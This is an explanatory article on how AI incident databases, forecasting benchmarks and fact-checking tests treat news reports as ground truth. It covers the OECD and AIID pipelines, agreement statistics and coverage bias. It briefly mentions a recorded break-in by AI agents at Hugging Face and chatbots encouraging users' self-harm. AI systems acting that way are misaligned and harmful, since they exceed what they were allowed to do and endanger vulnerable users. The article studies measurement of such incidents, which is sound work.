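# News Reports as Ground Truth in Evaluating AI Systems and Incidents

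## What it means to treat reporting as ground truth

In AI evaluation, ground truth means the true state of affairs that an answer key should match. Many answer keys come from journalism. Public databases collect news articles to count the harms that AI has caused. Forecasting tests resolve their questions using what credible outlets published, and tests of fact-checking software treat journalists' verdicts as the correct answers. All of these use published accounts in place of the facts, so the counts and scores are only as good as the match between the two.

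Suppose that on the evening of 3 March a self-driving delivery robot runs into a woman on a pavement and breaks her wrist. This is the event, which stays the same whether or not anyone writes about it. Two days later a local journalist publishes an article about the collision, which is a report. A reader sends the article to a public database of AI incidents, which are roughly events in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm, though definitions differ. An editor there writes an entry with a date, a short title and the name of the robot's maker. This entry is a record. A researcher who wants to know how many people delivery robots hurt that year downloads the database and counts the entry as one injury. The record now serves as a label, the answer that an evaluation treats as correct. The label is then used to calculate a score. The year's total goes up by one, or a language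 model that had put the chance of such an injury at 80% gets credit for a good forecast. The journalist, the editor and the researcher can all do their parts without having seen the robot.

The ground truth in this case is that a self-driving robot broke a woman's wrist on 3 March. The label, "one injury", matches it, but the researcher has only the label and needs another source to check it, perhaps the hospital's notes or the robot's sensor log. Medical statisticians call such a source a reference standard. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test* quotes a definition of it as the "best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present. Even the best available source can be wrong. The hospital may have recorded "fall" without mentioning a robot. According to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*,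 researchers often assume that their standard is free of error, which can make a new test look better or worse than it is.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes between comparing a test with a reference standard and comparing it with anything else, and the type of comparison determines which performance measures the test's maker may report. Writers on AI use the terms "reference standard" and "ground truth" more loosely. The review *Scope and challenges of machine learning-based diagnosis and prognosis in clinical dentistry* has a section headed "Reference standard (ground truth)" and says a few lines later that such standards are often imperfect. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, labels a column of a fact-checking organisation's ratings "Ground Truth".

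### Three uses of news as an answer key

The first practice is compiling databases of AI incidents mainly from news articles. Two examples are the AI Incident Database, which is modelled on the records US transport agencies keep of failures and crashes, and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD's monitor also lists AI hazards, events in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm. Researchers and officials then count the entries by year, company or type of harm, and treat the totals as evidence of how much harm AI is doing.

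Forecasting tests use news to determine whether predicted events happened. An AI system gives a probability that some event will happen by a set date, such as that a robot will injure a pedestrian in the city by 31 March. After that date, a resolver decides whether the event happened, and this decision is called the resolution. The resolver may be a platform's staff, a vote, or, increasingly, another AI model with a search tool. Some researchers create the questions from articles that already contain the answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had one language model read news stories and write questions whose answers it copied word for word from the text. They call the copied answer the "ground-truth answer".

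In fact-checking, the label is a journalist's judgement of a claim. If the robot company's spokesman had said that its machines never hurt anyone, a fact-checker might have rated the statement false, and a test would check whether an AI system also rates it false. Many of these labels come from PolitiFact, a US organisation that grades political statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Existing work "routinely uses them as a benchmark", according to *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026), which tests automated ratings on 1,165 PolitiFact claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses PolitiFact's whole archive from 2007 to October 2024. These ratings involve more interpretation than a report of a broken wrist, because someone has to decide which statements count as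 "half true".

### Why evaluators use news

News reports have several advantages as ground truth. They are public, so a sceptic can usually read the article behind a label. They appear quickly, while a court or a regulator may take years over the same event. They also cover a wide range of events. Chandak and colleagues started from about 248,000 articles in five outlets, from Forbes to the Hindustan Times, and ended with some 52,000 questions. Using news also takes little labour, especially when a machine does the reading. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that a person resolving their questions carefully needed 13 minutes for each, even with AI assistance. At that rate, their full set of 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. They had AI agents resolve the questions from the web instead.

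Researchers also use news reports because in most areas they would otherwise have no count of incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI incident databases depend on what the trade and news media have already published, and have no professional investigators like those who establish what happened after an air crash. Official reporting schemes do not yet fill the gap. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the legal duties in force. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but gives no authority the job of pooling or publishing the reports. California's law covers a handful of frontier developers and only very severe events, far worse than a broken wrist, and it also does not provide for public disclosure. As of May 2026, they found no other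 jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents as such, apart from New York, where a similar law is due to take effect in 2027.

Treating news reports as ground truth can introduce four kinds of error. A collision may be missing from the data because no journalist heard about it. A report may misdescribe an injury, turning a broken wrist into a sprained ankle. A report may appear after the researcher has closed the year's count. Finally, five outlets may rewrite the same article, making one confirmation look like five.

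### Happening, being reported and being ruled

Evaluators often treat "it happened", "it was credibly reported", and "the resolver or editor said so" as the same statement. They are easy to confuse in the robot's case because all three are true, but small changes to the story would make some false while others stayed true.

Suppose the woman takes a taxi to the hospital and never speaks to a journalist. She was injured, but no outlet reported it and no editor entered it in the database. Now suppose two reputable papers write that a robot knocked a man down, but a video then shows him tripping over the kerb while the robot stops a metre short. An editor who has seen the video leaves the story out of the database. In this case, the press credibly reported an injury that neither happened nor was officially recorded. Finally, suppose a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, has an open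 question about robot injuries in March. A trader proposes "Yes" based on a rumour, and nobody objects in time. The market pays out with "Yes" as the official answer, although no robot touched anyone and no newspaper reported that one had.

This last version follows the ordinary procedure of Polymarket, a large prediction market. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. The question goes to a vote among holders of a digital token only after two disputes. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, an explainer for users, describes the procedure to explain how a real baseball market, Astros against Dodgers, ended with the wrong answer.

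Institutions that produce labels are fairly clear about whether a label means that something happened or that a source reported it, but they don't all choose the same meaning. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, aims to resolve questions according to what happened. By default, its staff treat a named source as an approximation to the truth, and they may re-resolve a question if the first answer proves wrong. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* makes an exception for questions about the source itself, such as when the World Health Organization will announce that a pandemic has ended.

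Many Polymarket questions are resolved by a "consensus of credible reporting", so the answer depends on what the press has reported. Polymarket Guide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting* defines this as agreement among several reputable outlets that have each confirmed the matter independently, though one clear and uncontested report from a major news agency may be enough. Traders can successfully dispute a proposed outcome that lacked adequate evidence when it was submitted, even if it turns out to be true. If the robot broke the wrist on 3 March and the paper reported it on 5 March, traders could still successfully dispute a correct proposal of "Yes" submitted on 4 March.

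In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor describe the database's contents as publicly documented allegations and say the editors do not independently adjudicate each one. "A report is evidence", they write, and the database entry is the editors' account of the event.

Benchmarks and incident counts also treat unreported events differently. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model uses news articles to settle questions, instructs the model to mark a question as unresolvable if the event is "not reported". If a robot hit a woman and she told no journalist, a question about the incident would therefore be excluded from the test. In a count of reported incidents, the total would be the same as if the robot had never hit her.

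All of these rules are defensible, but people can mistake a label that settles one statement for one that settles another, and the mistake can be hard to spot. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their automated resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time. To get this figure, they had an expert forecaster resolve 100 of the questions by hand and treated the expert's answers as "ground truth". The automated resolver differed on four. This is good evidence that it can replace a careful person, but the test compares one ruling with another, so it would show no error where the published sources misled both resolvers.

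### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Researchers use a few standard measures of how well a source matches a reference standard, how well two sources match each other, and how good a forecast was.

**Sensitivity and specificity** come from medical testing. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a test correctly identifies a diseased patient, and specificity as the probability that it correctly identifies a healthy one. In news reporting, events take the place of patients. Suppose a city has camera footage of 1,000 close encounters between robots and pedestrians and uses it as the reference standard. The footage shows an injury in 50 of them. The local press reported an injury in 20 of those 50 and also, wrongly, in 19 of the 950 harmless encounters. Sensitivity is 20/50, or 40%, and specificity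 is 931/950, or 98%. The press total of 39 injuries looks fairly close to the true 50, although nearly half of the 39 never happened. Calculating specificity also requires a list of occasions when nothing went wrong, which an incident database does not contain.

**Pearson correlation**, written *r*, measures how closely two series of numbers follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1:

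$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

If robots injure 2, 4, 6 and 8 people in four successive months and the press reports 1, 1, 2 and 4 of them, *r* is 10/√(20 × 6), or about 0.91. The correlation is high even though the press missed 12 of the 20 injuries. If the press had reported exactly half of the injuries each month, *r* would have been 1. Correlation can show that a source follows the rises and falls in injuries, but not how many it leaves out.

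**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two people, or two systems, who sort the same items into categories. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two editors read 100 articles and decide whether each describes an AI incident. Both answer yes to 20 and no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each editor answering yes to ten. They agree on 80% of the articles, but each answered yes 30% of the time, so two editors guessing at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), about 0.52. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means full agreement, which two editors can also reach by sharing the same misconception.

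The **Brier score** measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to a robot injury in March and 30% to another in April, and the resolver answers "Yes" for March and "No" for April, the score is (0.2² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.065. If the resolver misses the local paper's article about the March injury and answers "No" for both months, the same forecasts score (0.8² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.365. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. On the questions of Bosse and colleagues, three 2025 models scored between 0.134 (Gemini 3 Pro) and 0.179 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), so real systems can differ by a few hundredths of a point. Chandak and colleagues use the same name for an adapted version in which higher is better. In their version,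 a correct answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.96, and a wrong one scores −0.64.

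## How news articles become incident records

In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The group had allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) each have one entry for this case. Because entries count cases rather than victims, a delivery robot that breaks one woman's wrist would also add one to each total.

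Editors at the AIID decide which events to group into one entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries they added between May and July 2026. Delivery robots from two companies reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and each crash has its own entry. Waymo's driverless cars entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, and these cases share one entry. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which is also one entry, although separate entries for each user would outnumber all the others in the database.

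The two databases also define an incident differently. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID defines it as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* requires actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A case without such harm can be at most a hazard.

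A delivery robot that swerves just in time to miss a child is therefore an incident in the AIID and a hazard in AIM. AIM's hazard category also includes much more than near misses. In September 2026, AIM recorded the US Air Force's plan to buy at least 1,000 combat drones as a hazard because the drones could plausibly kill someone once built.

### The OECD's automated pipeline

Every step that OECD describes is automated. The process starts at Event Registry, a commercial platform that handles more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters, which it calls "events". OECD retrieves the clusters that carry AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". Suppose Event Registry clusters three outlets' articles about the robot collision of 3 March. If none of the cluster's tags related to AI, OECD would not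 retrieve it.

Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, using a short summary of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model, discards those that seem unrelated, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest again. The same two models next classify each article in the cluster from its own text. The cluster gets the most common class among its articles, even if this overturns the first decision.

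This could change how the robot case is classified. The local paper reports the broken wrist, while two national papers mention it in features about whether robots belong on pavements. If the models class the first article as an incident and the other two as hazards, the event is recorded as a hazard, even though the woman was injured. The rule protects against a misleading summary and prevents one misread article from deciding the class of a widely covered event. But it counts every article equally, including those that outlets have copied from one another.

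Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the record's title and summary and fills in the country, the type and severity of harm, and the people affected. It works from three articles from different outlets, which the OECD picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. These may not include the article by the local journalist who interviewed the woman.

Before creating a record, the system checks whether AIM already has one for the same event. It converts the new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with the embeddings of existing summaries by cosine similarity:

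$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system takes the ten closest summaries, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with the new summary. If none does, the system creates a new record in AIM.

The process runs daily on clusters of articles that are one to four days old. The OECD adds articles to a record for only four days and acknowledges that later ones are likely to be recorded as separate events. If the robot's maker recalled its fleet on 20 March, coverage of the recall could cause the same broken wrist to be counted twice.

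OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards it identifies each day. One is about 10, out of roughly 1,000 AI-related clusters, and the other, elsewhere on the same page, is an average of 30. Both figures were still there on 2 December 2026, and the text had not changed since September 2025. The growth of the public list suggests that the higher figure is closer. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 incidents and hazards in May 2026, and OECD listed about 19,027 by mid-November, so the list grew by roughly 25 a day.

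The AIM total sometimes falls. OECD listed about 17,629 entries on 15 September and about 17,048 three days later, without giving a reason. By early October the total had risen to about 18,100. The drop may have come from OECD reclassifying records from before November 2024 with its newer method. Anyone who cites an AIM total therefore needs to include the date.

The classification has probably changed too, even though OECD's published description of the method has not. Each record on the public list comes with an AI-generated explanation of its class, and these explanations now include two classes that are not in the description, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use".

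Errors in merging articles can split one event into separate records or combine unrelated events in one. On 12 September 2026, AIM added one hazard about AI company leaders calling for slower development and another about Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to slow down, which seem to cover the same announcement. A record from 4 September combines the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with an unrelated lawsuit over the use of news articles to train AI.

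Many of the hazards are only warnings. The OECD list for 13 November 2026 includes a Federal Reserve survey in which market participants named AI as a risk to financial stability, and speeches in Dublin by Geoffrey Hinton and other AI experts who fear superintelligent systems. The OECD's subtitle for AIM, "automated media discourse monitor", describes these entries well. A researcher who includes them in a count of dangerous events is partly counting how often prominent people express concern.

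### Submissions and editors at the AIID

People do most of the work of turning news articles into records at the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, built the first collection. Yoon took search terms from an existing set of links and opened the relevant results on the first three pages of Google. The collection excluded hypothetical and academic cases and those without real harm. Its makers say it represents "public incidents", not all known ones.

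Since then the AIID has relied on submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 by May 2026, and that 4,932 of these came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search foreign-language sources. Human editors then decide whether a submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. They can add an incident long after it happened, and one entry added between May and July 2026 is dated January 2020.

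Some of the source material comes from outside journalism. Of the five latest reports on the AI Incident Database's front page on 16 November 2026, only the one about the Taipei scam came from a news outlet. The other four were notices from organisations with direct knowledge of the case, such as the Japanese city of Toyooka, whose self-driving bus had hit a stone wall. Such notices avoid mistakes a journalist might introduce, but they contain only what the organisation chose to publish.

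The editors also search for incidents themselves, which affects the totals. According to Atherton, the AIID added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 in the three after that. About 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and searched back through the local press for earlier cases, having already run similar searches of Balkan news sources and fact-checking services in the spring. These searches improve the collection by recovering events that English-language media had ignored. But they also make the 36% rise from 109 to 148 weak evidence that AI did more harm, and Atherton warns readers against treating the clusters as such evidence.

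### Two larger collections of reports

AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, has more than 4,500 reports, according to *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The paper's dataset, also called RiskNet, combines material from AIAAIC and AIID with far larger news collections, including 674 million articles from the open archive Common Crawl News, 8.8 million Chinese-language articles, and nearly 3 million negative stories about AI from a commercial supplier.

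Zhang and colleagues screen the big news archives for AI keywords, then use a language model to identify concrete events. To count as an event-level report, an article must identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and at least a time or a place. The model classifies policy debates and expert commentary separately, and this group would presumably include most of AIM's warnings. This filter is sensible, but it will also exclude slow or widespread harms that have no obvious date or location.

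To group the remaining articles into incidents, Zhang and colleagues retrieve up to 300 candidate matches for each article: the 150 most similar in full text and the 150 most similar in facts such as the actor, cause and outcome. A classifier then estimates the probability that two articles describe the same incident. It is trained on data from the AIID and AIAAIC, so it learns from human editors' earlier decisions about what counts as one incident. If those editors tended to lump related cases together, RiskNet will probably do the same on a much larger scale.

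### Why the totals differ

In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. By mid-November the newest visible entry in the AIID was number 1828. The numbering runs slightly ahead of the count (it had already reached 1470 by the end of April), so the AIID probably held around 1,800 incidents by mid-November.

Even without hazards, AIM had more than six times as many incidents as the AIID in May. The gap was wider in a study of harm to workers, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025), for which Ledford searched both databases on 1 August 2024. AIM listed workers among the people affected in 600 incidents, with 6,744 articles attached. The AIID had no such category, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the articles for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "workplace", and examined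 the 126 incidents that came up. Only 57 involved harm or risk to workers from AI in the workplace.

These numbers measure different things. Ledford limited the AIM search to the United States from January 2023 onwards, while the AIID search covered every country and year, which should have narrowed the gap. But AIM marked 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats, and Ledford kept speculative harms out of the AIID set. Without the future threats, AIM's total drops to about 390. AIM also counted people who build AI systems as affected workers, whereas Ledford excluded the internal affairs of AI companies. The remaining difference may come as much from labelling as from how many harms each database found.

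AIM's 600 incidents also came from an older pipeline, which OECD's *Event Registry data* describes. Until November 2024, a trained text classifier looked for sentences that linked two names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, through an AI incident. The definition was looser. It included "deviations from expected performance" and counted even a simple statistical credit score as AI. In testing, 89% of the sentences the classifier flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real ones. However, 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents, whereas OECD keeps only 1 to 3 of every 100 AI-related clusters on an ordinary day. Precision in live use was therefore probably lower, although the developers had deliberately made the negative test examples difficult. A second model, which sorted incidents by type of harm, had only 57% precision and recall, so searches that depend on those categories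 will contain errors too.

### A worked example: chatbots and self-harm

Using both databases to answer one precise question removes some of these differences. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations per year a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

For the AIID, the researchers used a language model to find the matching entries and estimate how many instances of harm each one described, since an entry may concern a single death or hundreds of cases. In a small comparison on two questions, the model's matches differed from human readers' matches no more than the readers' differed from each other, though the researchers caution that the sample was too small to prove much. AIM cannot be downloaded in bulk, so they filtered its list by country, task and harm, and combined batches of up to 100 results.

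| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Instances of harm in those entries, as estimated by the model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |

Both AIID matches for 2024 are individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six concern individual people, three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three are composite stories, which describe a pattern instead of a single event. The composite stories are a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seem designed to promote suicide and other harms. The OpenAI statement and the persona assessment account for almost all of the 10,000 or more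 instances. But a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful reply, so the model's total includes people at risk as well as the harm the researchers set out to count.

Most of AIM's 77 matches for 2025 are reports of self-harm, articles about the resulting lawsuits, or composite stories about how chatbots respond to users in distress. Removing the composites and merging the duplicates left three cases, in which four people were harmed.

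Depending on the row, harm grew threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or at least five-thousandfold in a year. The two databases probably draw on mostly the same coverage, so most of this spread comes from how they and the researchers turned articles into counts. No row comes close to the number of conversations in the question, which Mengesha and colleagues estimate to be in the millions, based on company figures and surveys.

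They argue that even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. The OECD made a similar point when it launched AIM, calling the incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". The argument is convincing for harmful conversations, since 77 is tiny next to several million, but much less so for rare events that attract heavy coverage. As a count of Americans who died or hurt themselves after such conversations in 2025, AIM's 77 entries would overstate the number of distinct cases in AIM by a factor of about 25. The true number might still be higher than 77, but the entries would not be evidence of that.

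## Which events get reported and which do not

A database built from news contains only events that somebody reported. It can still be useful if the events are missing at random. If a newspaper reported a random half of all robot injuries, the total would be too low, but each robot maker's share would be about right. Coverage bias is a systematic difference between the events that get reported and those that do not. If the paper's journalists all live in the city centre and hear only about injuries there, robots will look dangerous in the centre and harmless in the suburbs. More articles from the same journalists would not correct this.

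### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm happens and someone could notice it.
- Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
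- Scope: the case fits the database's definition.

One of their examples of an event likely to pass all six is a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. Their example of an unlikely one is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the pattern.

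They put no numbers on the filters, so the rates below are invented. Each rate is the share of events reaching a filter that get through it, so multiplying all six gives the share of events that reach the database.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Biased credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Recording | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Disclosure | 0.95 | 0.30 |
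| Capture | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Scope | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All six | 0.86 | 0.014 |

The crash is never much more than three times as likely as the biased model to pass any one filter, yet it is about 60 times as likely to end up in the database. If there were 10 fatal crashes and 1,000 biased models in the world, the database would hold about 9 crashes and 14 models, and the two problems would look similar in size.

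*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 recorded AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. This suggests that disclosure depends heavily on victims, journalists and other outsiders, though the companies didn't necessarily hide the rest. The law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors, and they may have acknowledged some incidents elsewhere. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes.

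*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares how different databases define an incident. AIAAIC defines it as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Read literally, this definition would exclude a credit model that had treated the same postcodes unfairly for six years, even after a newspaper exposed it, because the unfair treatment was not sudden.

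### Self-driving cars in California

To measure coverage bias, researchers need a second record that does not depend on the press. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has one for self-driving cars, because it requires companies testing them to report, within 10 days, any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports as the closest available approximation to ground truth and compared them with the AIID.

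Their AIID series has 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, with 565 reports attached, from July 2014 to February 2025. The comparison starts in January 2019. From then on, the AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month and the state had 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. News can lag behind events, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind the state. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

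They then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, which range from "No Evidenced Occurrence" through "Rapid Expansion" to "Rare and Mitigated". The phase depends on the month's count and whether the counts are rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, which is hardly better than guessing.

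The last test looked for lasting shifts using an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series wherever its average level seems to change, with a penalty for each extra division. In the state's data it found shifts in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. In the AIID it found shifts in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024, so three of the state's five shifts did not appear in the news record, and one shift appeared only there.

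Abraham and colleagues think the missed shifts reflect changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. The August 2023 shift came two months too early to be an effect of the suspension. Cruise's own collision reports are better evidence, because they fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and the algorithm placed a break at the suspension. In the AIID, the average number of incidents rose slightly over the next six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage, although chance could easily explain a rise that small.

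### How much of the gap is coverage bias

Even perfect press coverage would not have made the two series agree, because they count different things.

The state's reports include many collisions that few people would call AI incidents, because a company has to file a report even if a human was driving its test car or another driver scraped its bumper. *Txt2Sce* (2025), which turns crash reports into simulated driving tests, started with 387 reports and had 180 left after removing rear-end collisions. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) started with 615 and kept 322 after limiting them to two-vehicle crashes in which the self-driving system was on.

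The AIID series, by contrast, includes events outside California and incidents with Teslas, whose driver-assistance software requires human supervision. One non-collision entry, from May 2021, concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented that software. Abraham and colleagues excluded the Tesla cases only later, when they asked what experts could learn from the AIID.

The state's record also has gaps. *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires reports of collisions involving cars operating on a testing permit, but the California DMV also issues deployment permits. The DMV's list of collision reports has no Cruise report dated 2 October 2023, the day of the pedestrian-dragging crash, perhaps because the car was not operating on a testing permit. The reference standard therefore seems to lack the most consequential robotaxi crash of the period, which the AIID includes.

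The calculation also has problems. January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, but Abraham and colleagues report results for 85, which would extend to January 2026, eleven months after their AIID data ends. Their method fills months without incidents with zeros, so the AIID may appear to have had no incidents in those eleven months only because the data stopped. They also write that the state had at least one collision in every month, but the DMV's list has none dated April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023.

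The kappa of 0.062 is low partly because of how the months were labelled. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which automatically put those months in "No Evidenced Occurrence". The state's data never received that label, so the two series could agree in 39 months at most. They agreed in 13. If the state's phases were distributed over those 39 months as they were over all 85, kappa for the 39 months would be about 0.15, which is still poor.

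Small numbers weaken the correlation too. Suppose the state records *m* collisions in an average month, with variance *V*, and the press reports each one with the same probability *p*, so that there is no coverage bias at all. The expected correlation between the two monthly counts is then roughly

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{pV}{pV + (1-p)\,m}}$$

If an average month has nine collisions, with a standard deviation of five (so *V* is 25), and an unbiased press reports one collision in twelve, *r* is about 0.45 rather than 1. These inputs are invented but close to the real figures. The measured *r* of 0.123 is lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.33 if the 85 months are independent.

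AIID counts are therefore a poor substitute for California's collision counts, but 0.123 does not measure how biased the press is. A fairer test would compare only collisions in California that involved permit holders' cars, and would separate injuries from scratched paint. Coverage might be good for injuries and almost absent for scratches, and the missing reports would then matter much less to someone counting injuries.

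Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the incidents instead of relying on a model to analyze the counts. As a demonstration, they used the AI Incident Database (AIID) to identify three turning points in California's self-driving car industry: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. The demonstration is weak evidence for the method because they already knew how the industry had developed.

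### Newspapers, wars and protests

Social scientists had this problem long before anyone studied AI incidents, because much of the data on wars and protests also comes from newspapers. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Nils Weidmann compared news-based records of violence in Afghanistan with the military's records. Earlier research had found more violence in places with mobile phone coverage, and a researcher with only the news data could have concluded that phones cause violence. Weidmann found that the link was at least partly due to reporting, since news of an attack gets out more easily where people have phones.

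*The Use of Newspapers in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl et al., 2004) reviews studies that compare newspaper coverage of protests with police records. Newspapers give more coverage to protests that are large, violent, nearby or about a subject already in the news. The same factors could affect coverage of AI incidents. For example, a chatbot's mistake is probably more likely to be reported when chatbots are already in the news.

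### Languages, regions and the people who search

An incident can pass the first four filters and still fail at capture because nobody at the database reads the language. Atherton's Balkan searches in early 2026 turned up fake videos in which well-known people appeared to recommend medical products. A Croatian video from 2023 used the footballer Luka Modrić, and three more followed in Croatia between August and October 2024. There were also three from Bulgaria in 2024, one from Albania and one from Kosovo. Local sources had documented such cases, some more than two years before they reached the AIID.

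These searches also changed which kind of harm looked most common. Of the 109 incidents that the AIID added between February and April 2026, the largest group was scams using synthetic media, with 22. At least nine of these were the Balkan cases. Without those nine, the group would have had 13, fewer than the 16 cases of political misinformation (at least one of which was also from Bulgaria). Other regions with just as many scams may have none in the database because no editor has searched there yet.

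When collectors put in less effort, a database can record fewer incidents even if no fewer occurred. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attributed to limits in data collection rather than a real fall in incidents. They were students analysing the database for a course, and they don't show how they ruled out a real fall. Still, their explanation is more plausible than a sudden improvement in safety, because companies were adopting AI so fast that year.

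### Slow and private harms

Some harms involve no single event that news outlets can report. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's AIM. They classified each incident by the main type of harm to the individual child. The most common was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, many of which involved AI-generated nude images. Sexual exploitation accounted for another 131, and addiction or compulsive use for 79.

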